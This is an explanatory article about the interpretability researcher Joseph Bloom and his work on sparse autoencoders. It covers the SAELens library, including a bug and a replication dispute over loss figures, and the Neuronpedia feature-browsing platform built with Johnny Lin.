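# Joseph Bloom and shared open-source tools for interpretability research

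## Who is Joseph Bloom, and why did he start building tools?

Joseph Bloom is an AI safety researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. He wrote SAELens, a software library for training and using sparse autoencoders, and co-founded Decode Research, the organisation behind SAELens and the website Neuronpedia. He now runs the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Bloom came to interpretability from biology in 2022 and spent more than a year on research that, by his own account, did not advance the field much. SAELens came out of the work he did next.

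### Why single neurons looked unreadable

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. Each of the model's twelve layers in turn computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one point in the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a probability for every possible next token.

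Anyone with a copy of the model can print these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard. The natural place to start is the neuron, a single unit inside a layer that outputs one number, but one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a small model with one layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons became active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so an observer learns very little from seeing that it is active.

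They mainly suspected superposition. On this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept gets its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of activations. These combinations overlap, but the overlaps seldom cause much interference because any one stretch of text involves only a few concepts.

The Anthropic team tried and failed to train a model whose neurons each respond to one thing, and a small calculation shows why. Take a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron switches on for the first kind only, the model gets that kind right and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for two of the four kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2,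 about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two kinds of text, even though there is no superposition here. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and used a second network to look for the directions afterwards.

Researchers have since reopened the question of how often individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its early evidence, and estimated that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they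 sampled. A Goodfire companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), showed that switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same loss budget to 23 open models and found less encouraging results, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Bloom had none of this evidence in late 2023, and with the models and tools of that time, neurons looked like a poor place to start.

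### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and ideally each feature matches one concept. The SAE has two halves. Given an activation x, the encoder computes how strongly each feature is present:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

W_enc is a grid of learned weights with one row per feature, and each row acts as a detector for its feature. The two b terms are learned offsets. ReLU turns every negative result into zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

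x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, a list as long as the activation itself. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the total feature strength multiplied by λ, a coefficient the researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues also fixed the length of every feature direction at 1. Without a constraint like this, an SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

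In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32 times as many features as there are numbers in the activation, or 768 × 32 = 24,576 features. In each SAE, W_enc and W_dec together hold about 37.7 million weights. A set of twelve SAEs, one for each layer, holds about 453 million, more than three times the 124 million in GPT-2 small.

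In general, 24,576 feature strengths can't be recovered from 768 numbers, because infinitely many combinations of features would add up to the same activation. The sparsity penalty narrows the choice by favouring combinations with little total feature strength. The model may not use the favoured combination, so Bricken and colleagues checked feature by feature. One feature tracked Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. When they subtracted the feature from the model's activations, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. They found no similar neuron in the model. However, they had picked this feature because it was easy to test, and they admitted that they had no single satisfactory measure of how good an SAE is.

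One number researchers watch is L0, the average number of features active on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser description. Bloom's SAE for the tenth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers had an L0 of about 71, or 0.3 per cent of the dictionary. A dead feature is one that never activates. Because ReLU holds it at zero, training can't correct it, and its place in the dictionary is wasted. The opposite fault is a dense feature, which is active on more than about one token in a hundred. Dense features improve the reconstruction a great deal but usually have no meaning a person can name. Raising λ tends to produce dead features and lowering it tends to produce dense ones. Bloom said that avoiding both had been "a bit of an art form".

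To measure the harm an SAE does, a researcher runs the language model, replaces the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction partway through, and checks how much the cross-entropy loss rises. A higher loss means the model is worse at predicting the next token. GPT-2 small normally has a loss of about 3.3, which is equivalent to choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. With that same SAE in place, the loss was 3.45, equivalent to 31 or 32 tokens, so the reconstruction keeps most but not all of the information the model needs.

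### From proteins to grid worlds

Bloom took a double degree in computational biology and statistics at the University of Melbourne, and worked as a student in a protein engineering lab that used machine learning. The lab lost its funding, which put him off academic science. He began a business analytics degree, planning to earn money and give it away, and then spent two years at a start-up in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. There he wrote Python and R packages, developed algorithms and published a paper benchmarking the company's product. In 2022 a bleak essay on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, persuaded him that nobody else would solve the problem for him. He left the job with a grant to retrain, and spent two to three months comparing AI safety with pandemic prevention before choosing AI safety.

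Bloom's first project came out of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineering Accelerator, a course in the practical skills of AI safety research. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom (2023) examined the inner workings of a decision transformer, a model that learns to play a game by predicting the next action from the current view and a target score. It plays well or badly depending on whether the target is high or low. Such a model imitates agents with goals but is small enough to examine piece by piece, and Bloom hoped it might show how goals are represented inside a model.

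The game was a small grid with moving obstacles and a goal square. He switched off one component at a time and traced obstacle avoidance to one part of the model and much of the goal avoidance (when the target score was −1) to another. He called the result a proof of concept and did not claim rigour. He also reported that he had mistakenly fed objects to the model as code numbers, 6 for an obstacle and 8 for the goal. This made the value for an obstacle three-quarters of the value for the goal, and early versions of the model avoided both.

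He was already building tools at this stage. To study the model, he wrote an app that let him play the game by hand while watching the model's internal numbers change, and he published it with the code. For the follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, he spent four months on a pipeline for training such models, which he expected others could reuse. He thought the app was possibly the best part of the project. His list of future projects included a similar app for language models, which he called essential.

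By 2023 Bloom was also one of the two maintainers of TransformerLens, a Python library he had used for his decision transformers. It loads models like GPT-2 and lets users record and change any activation inside them as they run. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, because he was frustrated with the tools available to people outside the big companies. Bloom also led the career development programme at ARENA, according to his profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects.

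When Bloom gave advice to newcomers in 2023, he thought many people entering the field did too much theory or too much hands-on work. Those who focused on theory got little feedback from reality and had trouble winning grants. Those who focused on hands-on work could run experiments but couldn't explain why they mattered, which made it hard to choose their next project. He wanted people to be able to do both so that they didn't have to wait for a colleague to do the other part. He attributed his own balance between the two to his years at the start-up and his impatience. He said that helping Nanda and the ARENA team had led to useful conversations but had also distracted him somewhat. He didn't yet think of himself as especially successful, and he warned that winning grants didn't prove good judgement.

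### The change of direction

Bloom's Manifund project raised $51,400 in 2023, nearly all of it from two $25,000 grants. Manifund lists one under Marcus Abramovitch's name. In the comments on the project, Bloom discussed whether he should be working alone. Google DeepMind had recently interviewed him and turned him down. One respected researcher had told him he might be learning more on his own than he would inside an organisation, but Nanda disagreed. Bloom agreed that mentorship was useful and said he would look for a mentor.

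Around the turn of 2024 he wrote his funders an unusually frank progress report on Manifund, describing two results. With Jay Bailey he had found how a grid-world model represented its surroundings and had edited that representation. They published this work in October 2023 as *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*. With Matthew Watkins he had studied spelling in GPT-J, a language model that receives words as tokens rather than letters. They located the information about letters inside the tokens and deleted some of it. The model then tended to give a later letter of the same word, which neither had expected. Bloom concluded that finding a concept inside a model doesn't tell you what will happen when you change it.

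Overall, he concluded that he could not claim to have "moved the needle" much on alignment or interpretability. Neither post had attracted many readers. Some researchers had praised the work but took its slow pace as a sign that he should change course. He partly blamed his original decision to study toy models in grid worlds, which makes sense if language models are too hard to study directly. They had turned out to be easier to study than he had assumed.

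SAEs were a large part of the reason. Before switching to them, Bloom checked with his two main funders and Nanda, who all agreed. He had also said he would look for a mentor, and MATS, a mentored research programme in AI safety, placed him with Nanda in its fifth cohort, over the winter of 2023–24. Arthur Conmy supervised him as well. To run the experiments he had in mind, Bloom wrote his own library for training SAEs, building on a few existing open-source ones. The report to his funders describes the library as support for that research, and he had no plan at this point to make software for the whole field.

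He was excited by a comparison from his old subject, telling his funders that SAEs are to neural networks roughly what DNA sequencing is to cell biology. In his February 2024 post, he explained that much of modern biology relies on databases that connect genes and their products to things people care about, such as cancer. Knowing a genome doesn't cure a disease by itself, but no one would have thought of some treatments, including immune therapies for cancer, without that level of detail. He suggested that some kinds of AI misalignment might likewise be treatable only by people who can see inside the model.

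The comparison also gave him a way to test whether SAEs capture all the information they should, the first of two questions he set himself. If you sequence an organism's DNA, print a copy and put it back, the organism should live. Similarly, a model should still work when you replace its activations with an SAE's reconstruction. The rise in cross-entropy loss shows that it performs somewhat worse.

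The comparison is weaker for his second question, whether SAEs systematically misrepresent what they capture. Biologists know that DNA is made of four bases, and they can check a sequencing machine against a sample whose sequence they already have. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in GPT-2 to check an SAE against. An SAE's training rewards descriptions that use few features at a time, and Bloom saw no guarantee that this would lead it to the concepts the model really works with. He wanted a way to measure how far the SAE's features were from those concepts, beyond how well the model performed after the swap, but he didn't have one yet.

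Answering either question meant training many SAEs. Bloom estimated that one SAE on GPT-2 small would take 12 hours of computing at $3 an hour, and that covering the model would take 12 SAEs. He rounded the total of $432 to about $400 and called it a lower bound, since trying other settings or larger models would cost more. He thought his earlier budget of $10,000 a year might be too small by a factor of two to five, and said he would rather have access to a computing cluster than the money. His estimate of the cost per run soon looked high. In February 2024 he put the cost of a 20-hour run on a single graphics card at about $10. By then he had trained a full set of 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small, which he released with the code.

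## How does SAELens work, and does it make results easier to reproduce?

SAELens makes it easy to run an SAE that someone else trained, but it does less to help people retrain that SAE or agree on how good it is. Both problems came up in February 2024, when Bloom published his 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small and other researchers checked them.

### The first release

Each SAE reads the residual stream just before one of the model's twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. Bloom trained all of them on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The SAE for layer 8 had an L0 of about 65 and no dead features, and putting its reconstruction into the model raised the loss from 3.3 to 3.45. The loss with the reconstruction in place was lowest for layer 0, at 3.32, and highest for layer 11, at 3.57. The SAEs for the early layers had more dead features, including some 4,900 at layer 0, about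 a fifth of that SAE's total.

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom called these scores pretty good. A reader objected that a rise of 0.3 is roughly the gap between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Another commenter thought this was probably about right, but warned that the Pythia figures came from different text. Bloom then narrowed his claim, saying the scores were good compared with his earlier ones.

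The new SAEs also took much less time to train. A week earlier, Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with about 50,000 features on a billion tokens. With half the features and 30 per cent of the tokens, training took 3 hours and the scores were similar. If training time is proportional to both numbers, the smaller job explains the whole reduction, since 20 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3. Bloom credited three tricks for keeping the scores similar, which he had learned from Anthropic and from Arthur Conmy, one of his supervisors.

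The first trick, ghost gradients, revives dead features, which ordinary training can't correct. Bloom had previously used resampling, which resets dead features partway through training, but each reset made the loss jump and he had to wait for it to settle. Ghost gradients instead add a term to the loss for any feature that has been inactive for 5,000 steps. For these features an exponential replaces ReLU, so their strength is never zero and training can push them towards whatever part of the activation the SAE is failing to reconstruct.

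Learning-rate warm-up means starting with small adjustments to the weights and gradually making them larger. Conmy found that this kept features from dying early on. Bloom set the starting value of b_dec, the decoder's offset, to the geometric median of a sample of activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This seemed to prevent dense features, though he said the ordinary mean might work just as well.

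### The ghost-gradient bug

Within a day, a reader found that the ghost gradients weren't working. The code should have computed exp(z) for each dead feature, where z is the encoder's output before ReLU, but it computed exp(ReLU(z)). A dead feature's z is negative, so the faulty formula always gives exp(0), which is 1, while the correct one gives a value that rises with z, such as about 0.14 when z is −2. The encoder weights of a dead feature therefore still got no gradient, which was the problem ghost gradients were supposed to solve.

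Bloom ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one ingredient to see what it contributes. The SAEs were still quite good, but the later layers had few dead features simply because he had made the dictionaries smaller. He had made that change when he thought ghost gradients were already working, and the resulting improvement hid the bug. A corrected version of ghost gradients reduced the number of dead features further. He hadn't separately tested how much the warm-up helped, and his explanation for the faster training was also partly wrong. He had trained the released SAEs with the faulty code, so their early layers may have more dead features than they would have had with the correct version. A reader could catch the error overnight because Bloom had published the code as well as the weights.

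### The replication dispute

A disagreement about the loss took longer to resolve. Sam Marks, a researcher with his own SAE library, dictionary_learning, evaluated two of Bloom's SAEs with his code. His L0 figures were close to Bloom's, but his losses were far higher and stayed high when he switched to the dataset Bloom had used.

| SAE | Loss, Bloom | Loss, Marks | Loss, Marks on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
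| Layer 1 | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| Layer 7 | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |

A loss of 5.95 is equivalent to choosing among about 380 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.33 to choosing among 28. Marks thought each of them was equally likely to be the one with a bug.

Marks first suspected padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a standard length. Filler is easy to predict, so counting it would make the loss look better than it was. Bloom measured again on more text and got the same low losses. He also generated some text with an SAE in place, and it read about as well as the model's normal output. Bloom guessed that Marks had taken activations from the wrong point in the model, included padding or used different text. Marks had already checked the activations, and his second set of measurements ruled out the dataset as the cause.

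Bloom then tried one of Marks's SAEs in his own code and got very bad results. He decided that Marks's SAEs, unlike his, did not subtract b_dec before encoding. Marks replied with the lines of code that subtract it. Bloom withdrew the explanation after finding that his correction helped with some of Marks's SAEs but not others.

Logan Riggs, who had also been trying to replicate the results, found the cause. Bloom had trained and tested his SAEs on texts of 128 tokens. Marks had used longer texts, and the SAEs did much worse after the 128th token. When Marks limited his texts to 128 tokens, he got Bloom's results.

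Marks had trained his own SAEs on a small Pythia model, and they didn't have this problem. He offered two possible reasons. The first was that Pythia represents position differently from GPT-2 small, which adds a learned list of numbers to the residual stream for each position in the text. An SAE trained on 128 positions wasn't trained on the lists for later ones. The second was that he had trained on texts of varying length. Another commenter thought either difference alone would have been enough to avoid the problem.

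Both researchers had calculated the loss correctly. The SAEs did well on the task Bloom had trained them for, but Marks warned that on ordinary text things would "go off the rails pretty quickly". He suggested reporting the loss for both short and long texts. Bloom's list of training settings had included the learning rate, the sparsity penalty and the number of tokens, but not the length of the texts. *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the description published with the weights, also leaves it out. Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* page for the layer 6 SAE now gives the text length, along with the dataset and the exact point in the model where the SAE reads activations.

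The two researchers had also used the same names for different measurements. Both reported a mean squared error, but only Bloom scaled his by the variance of the activations. Marks found 54 per cent of the layer 1 features alive and Bloom found 83 per cent, because Marks had checked only 8,192 tokens. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 has a good chance of being missed in a sample that small.

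### From training to sharing

Bloom described his code at the time of the release as "pretty crazy". The first packaged version of SAELens, 0.1.0, followed on 6 April 2024, according to the release list on piwheels' *sae-lens* page. Versions 1, 2 and 3 all came out between 27 April and 28 May. By convention, developers change the first number when an update may break users' existing code, so early users faced that risk repeatedly. On 1 May 2026, DepScope's *sae-lens* page listed 6.43.0 as the latest of 239 versions. It also showed about 18,000 downloads a week, though some downloads of any package like this come from automated systems.

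To train an SAE, the user picks a language model, a point inside it and a dataset. SAELens runs the text through the model and records the activations. Storing all the activations for Bloom's 300 million tokens would take about 920 gigabytes, at 768 numbers per token and four bytes per number. His code instead kept a buffer of about 500,000 activations, or 1.5 gigabytes, and refilled and shuffled it whenever training had used half. The shuffling mixes activations from many texts, so that no training batch comes mostly from one text.

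The trainer takes a batch from the buffer, 4,096 activations at a time in the maintainers' examples, and adjusts the SAE's weights. It also records measurements so the user can watch for problems such as too many dead features. With the settings in SAELens' *Training SAEs* guide, it runs a fuller evaluation every 600 steps. Since October 2025, users have been able to resume an interrupted run from a saved checkpoint, according to SAELens' *Releases* (2025). When training ends, SAELens saves the weights and a settings file. The user can upload both to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where anyone can load them by name.

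The SAELens documentation has a worked example using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The user loads an SAE by giving `SAE.from_pretrained()` the collection name `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical` and the SAE name `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`. This SAE works on activations from layer 12 of a model with about 2 billion parameters, and each activation is a list of 2,304 numbers. The `encode` function turns each activation into 16,384 feature strengths, and `decode` turns those back into 2,304 numbers.

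For a text of 128 tokens, the input is a grid of 128 × 2,304 numbers, the feature strengths form a grid of 128 × 16,384, and the output is the same size as the input. The SAE has about 75 million weights, which the user doesn't have to train. The documentation's example feeds in random numbers, which is enough to check that the sizes match. To learn anything about Gemma, the user has to supply real activations from layer 12.

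To reproduce an SAE's output, a researcher needs its settings as well as its weights. Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 2, a value of 1.5 becomes 0 and a value of 3 stays at 3. Someone who loaded the same weights into a program that used plain ReLU would keep the 1.5 and get a different reconstruction, and might not notice. SAELens also has a setting for whether to subtract b_dec before encoding, the detail that confused Bloom when he loaded Marks's SAE.

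### What changed in version 6

Version 6 of SAELens came out on 14 July 2025. By then researchers had invented several kinds of SAE that needed different options. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k strongest features on each token, so it needs a value for k but no threshold. Earlier versions of SAELens put the options for every architecture in one list. Version 6 gives each architecture its own class with its own options, according to the migration guide.

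The new version also separates the training code from the language model. The SAELens guide to extending the library describes one component that supplies batches of activations and another that trains on them. The trainer doesn't depend on where the activations came from, so they could come from a model that processes images. Some researchers had already copied Bloom's code and adapted it for this purpose. *saev*, a package for training SAEs on vision models, started as a copy of another developer's copy of Bloom's code.

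Users can add their own architectures. The example in SAELens' *Creating Custom SAE Architectures* is a Matryoshka SAE. One with 1,024 features might be trained to reconstruct the activation from all of them, from only the first 256, and from only the first 128. This affects only the training, so SAELens saves the result as an ordinary TopK SAE, which other people can load without the new code. Similarly, BatchTopK SAEs spread a fixed number of active features across a whole batch of tokens during training, but SAELens saves them as JumpReLU SAEs, whose output for one token doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

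The maintainers also removed many older options, saying that best practice had changed quickly and that so many choices daunted new users. They removed ghost gradients, and b_dec now always starts at zero instead of the geometric median. Of Bloom's three tricks, only learning-rate warm-up is still in the training guide. The maintainers also dropped the scaling of the squared error, which Marks had criticised because it changes the balance between accuracy and sparsity when activations get larger.

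As a result, nobody can repeat Bloom's February 2024 training runs with the current version unless they put the missing parts back. Even version 0.1.0 came after the original code, which had the bug. The trained SAEs are still available in the `GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted` repository. This fits the library's expected use, since the maintainers wrote that most users would load SAEs rather than train them.

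### Other libraries and the limits of a shared format

Marks's dictionary_learning is a toolkit for training SAEs and experimenting with the method. In early 2024, its loss used the square root of the squared error, so doubling every activation doubled both the error and the sparsity penalty, leaving their balance unchanged. In October 2025, the SAELens maintainers changed their Matryoshka code to match dictionary_learning's.

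EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, designed its library for larger models. One of its examples trains an SAE for every even-numbered layer of Llama 3 8B, a model about 65 times the size of GPT-2 small, on eight graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each. To save memory, the example stores the model's weights at lower precision and processes each batch in small pieces. The library computes activations as needed instead of storing them on disk. This makes very large runs practical, but users have to run the language model again each time they try different settings. Bloom's three-hour runs used a very different model and hardware, so we can't tell from these examples which library is faster.

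SAELens puts more emphasis on using SAEs after training. It can load SAEs from other projects, and users can write a loader for any format it doesn't yet support. It added Gemma Scope in version 3.14.0, according to Safety's *Sae-lens* changelog, and a set of Llama 3 SAEs from Goodfire in October 2025. That month the maintainers also added Temporal SAEs, another new architecture, with a test that compares their output with the original code's. *SAELens*, the project page by Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (2024), lists 58 contributors.

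A shared format with tests like this lets two researchers be confident that they are doing the same calculation with the same weights, but they may still use different text or different measures of quality. In 2024, Marks had the right weights and activations, but his loss for layer 1 was still 2.6 higher than Bloom's. Recording the text length would probably have shortened the argument, but someone would still have had to decide which length was the fair test. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *SAEBench* that most earlier work judged SAEs by indirect measures whose practical relevance was unclear.

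Other researchers have used the library to distribute new methods and to study existing SAEs. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) listed Matching Pursuit SAEs, from a separate research paper, among the library's recent additions. The Hugging Face user dams2005 trained SAEs on the open model OLMo 3 and published them in the SAELens format as *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*. The page's loading instructions still follow the style used before version 6, which the library accepts with a warning.

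Bloom's original SAEs were useful to others before the first packaged version came out. In March 2024 another researcher used them to test whether SAE errors are random noise. The researcher replaced GPT-2's activations with either an SAE's reconstruction or a randomly altered activation equally far from the original. The SAE's reconstruction changed the model's predictions more, which suggests that SAEs were missing something the model uses. The experiment needed only the trained weights, so the researcher didn't have to repeat Bloom's training.

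## What do Neuronpedia and Decode Research provide, and who keeps them running?

A researcher can't tell from an SAE's weights what its features respond to, so they have to run a lot of text through the model, record where each feature is active and read the results. Bloom's 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small have 294,912 features in total. Neuronpedia, a website built by the engineer Johnny Lin, shows these results on a public page for each feature. Decode Research maintains both the site and SAELens.

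### From a game to a research platform

Lin had worked at Apple and founded a privacy start-up before he turned to interpretability in 2023. He built the first public version of Neuronpedia in three weeks, as a word game. The player saw one neuron from GPT-2 small with the texts that activated it most, and either voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one. A language model then used the new explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token, and the explanation scored well if the predictions were close to its real activity. Lin paid about $0.24 for each score himself, so he limited players to three new explanations a day, and later raised the limit to ten.

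The game gained pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. That is roughly what you would expect if the players and GPT-4 were equally good. Lin also pointed out a flaw in the scoring. If a neuron was most active on "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" often scored higher than the more accurate "cat with a colour before it".

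Players soon noticed that many neurons responded to several unrelated things. Neel Nanda thought this problem was nearly insurmountable, though not fatal to the website, and suggested adding a button to mark a neuron as a mess. Lin had already listed "neurons are the wrong unit" among the ways his project might fail. He later added about 3,000 SAE features from other researchers.

When Bloom released his SAEs in February 2024, Lin wrote in the comments that he had put about the first 3,000 features from each layer on Neuronpedia and hoped Bloom didn't mind. Lin didn't know how Bloom wanted to be credited, so he named the set RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom", and the site still uses that name.

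A month later, *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024) presented the site as a platform for SAE researchers, with a year of grant funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. Lin worked on it full time, while Bloom set the overall direction and helped manage the product. Lin later credited Bloom's direction for the change of purpose, saying that the game had served only one part of one research question. They expected some of what they built to be useful only briefly. For example, researchers would have little use for a special viewer once they had used it to settle a hypothesis.

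### One feature, from raw text to public page

One feature in Bloom's SAEs concerns biological neurons. To make a page for a feature like this, Neuronpedia's software runs the language model and the SAE over random samples of text and records the feature's strength on each token. Bloom explained that the samples came from the model's training dataset and were the same length as the SAE's training texts, which avoids the mismatch behind his dispute with Sam Marks. The biological neuron feature is active on 0.033 per cent of tokens, or about one in 3,000.

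The results go on a feature dashboard, a page showing the texts that most activate the feature and the tokens it promotes. Anthropic designed the original layout, and the researcher Callum McDougall wrote the open-source version that Neuronpedia adopted. To find the promoted tokens, the software uses only the feature's direction, which it puts through the model's last step to score every possible next token. For this feature, "neurons" scores highest at 3.47, and the top ten also include "synaptic", "hippocampus" and "dopamine". The lowest-scoring tokens, such as "weather" and "Carnival", have no obvious theme, and their scores are all between −1 and 0.

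A language model then writes an explanation. Neuronpedia has two for this feature: "references to neurons in brain-related contexts" and "references to neurons and their characteristics". A sentence about artificial neural networks would fit the second but not the first. The promoted tokens suggest that the feature is about brains, but they show what the feature makes the model more likely to write next, which may differ from what activates it. A user can check by typing in a sentence about artificial neural networks. Neuronpedia's servers run the model on it and show how active the feature is on each token.

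Reading the top examples might not settle the question, even if they were all about brains. Neuronpedia's page for a feature in one of Google's Gemma 3 models draws on 238,145 texts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens. A feature as rare as the one for neurons would be active on about 40,000 of those tokens, far more than anyone will read on a dashboard. The strongest examples can also make a feature seem more specific to one concept than it is, as they would for Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature. *Announcing Neuronpedia* called live testing crucial for this reason.

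Users can also steer the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while it generates text. This tests whether the feature affects what the model does, which a list of texts can't show. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) illustrates steering with a model that normally replies that it has no feelings or preferences. With a set of pirate features turned up, it replies that its favourite activity is plundering for treasure.

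Every feature has a permanent link made up of the model, the SAE and the feature's number, so a researcher can point readers to the exact evidence for a claim. Researchers can also fetch a feature's record through Neuronpedia's API. In early 2024 Lin asked one user not to call the API "100,000 times in a loop". By June 2025 the site had reached a record 100,000 API calls a day (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*).

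The automatic explanations have needed the most improvement. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the early ones, which the launch post described as "not currently amazing". The method showed the explaining model the texts that most activated a feature, so it tended to miss features that predict what comes next. For example, one feature in a Gemma 2 model is most active just before the number 8, but with the old method even Claude 3.7 Sonnet described it as "citation numbers".

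In June 2025 Lin introduced a method that also shows the explaining model the promoted tokens and the tokens that follow each peak. It produced the explanation "say 8". For another feature, the old explanation was a mixture of locations, political words and code, and the new one was "cities". Lin warned that the method might miss subtle patterns in longer texts, though he hadn't yet found a case. Another Neuronpedia method, *np_acts-logits-general*, gives smarter explaining models fewer instructions. It produced the unscored explanation on the Gemma 3 page, "API followed by parenthesis". Scoring an explanation costs even more than writing one, so readers will often have to check explanations themselves.

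### Tens of millions of features

In March 2024 Neuronpedia had more than 600,000 dashboards, for Bloom's SAEs and a set by Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released that summer, required far more dashboards because it covered every layer of two of the open Gemma 2 models. Most earlier SAEs for modern language models covered a single layer, and many were for models that outsiders couldn't download.

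Decode planned 40 million dashboards for it, each with an automatic explanation. Decode had made about a fifth of them when it applied for money through Manifund, and it expected to spend the whole grant on computing. One supporter, Austin Chen, thought the application lacked detail. Lin replied that he had been unsure how much Google DeepMind would want him to reveal, and added more.

Lin released Neuronpedia's code as open source on 31 March 2025, along with more than 4 terabytes of data covering 11 models, more than 60 million features and other directions, and more than 50 million explanations. Until then, Decode had written the code for each collaboration itself, so its engineering time limited how many it could take on. Researchers could now write the parts specific to their own projects and leave the interface and scaling to Decode. They could also run a private copy of the site with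 their own models.

Lin hadn't done this earlier because the code needed work on security and documentation, and the database design was changing from week to week. Decode paused most major changes for two months to prepare the release. Even so, Lin thought the biggest risk was that the code was still too poorly documented or organised for others to use. He expected Decode to keep doing most of the work on collaborations for a while.

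By June 2025 three outside contributors had added code, including tests and a way to avoid downloading models twice, and Lin apologised for being slow to review contributions. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes two outside tools that build on the site, one that compares features side by side and one that applies a method from systems biology to Neuronpedia's graphs. Both depend on Neuronpedia's public data and formats, so they are better evidence for the value of sharing data than for the value of sharing the website's code.

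Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind trained more than a trillion parameters for it and stored about 110 petabytes of data. Researchers can use its tools for the versions of Gemma 3 that Google tuned for chat to study refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Neuronpedia hosts the public demonstration. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues reported more than 64 million features across ten models and were still uploading dashboards and explanations for some of them.

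### Beyond sparse autoencoders

A feature's page shows what activates the feature but not how the model combines it with others to reach an answer. In June 2025 Neuronpedia added circuit tracing, in its first collaboration with Anthropic. The user enters a prompt and gets an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model predicted the next token. The graph relies on transcoders, which are similar to SAEs and approximate what part of a layer computes. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June.

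That August, in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) used steering to test a graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph suggested that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When Lin suppressed the features for "capital", the model answered Texas. When he suppressed those for Texas, it answered Albany, the capital of New York, and when he added a California feature, it answered Sacramento. He considered this fairly strong evidence for the graph but not proof.

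Neuronpedia has since added methods that don't use a dictionary of features. One is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which the first describes an activation in English and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, warned that the descriptions can be wrong. They also had the first model describe some SAE features, and its descriptions were sometimes reasonable, though Lin and Chanin had no idea why. When they tried to use the second model to score existing explanations, the scores were almost always very bad.

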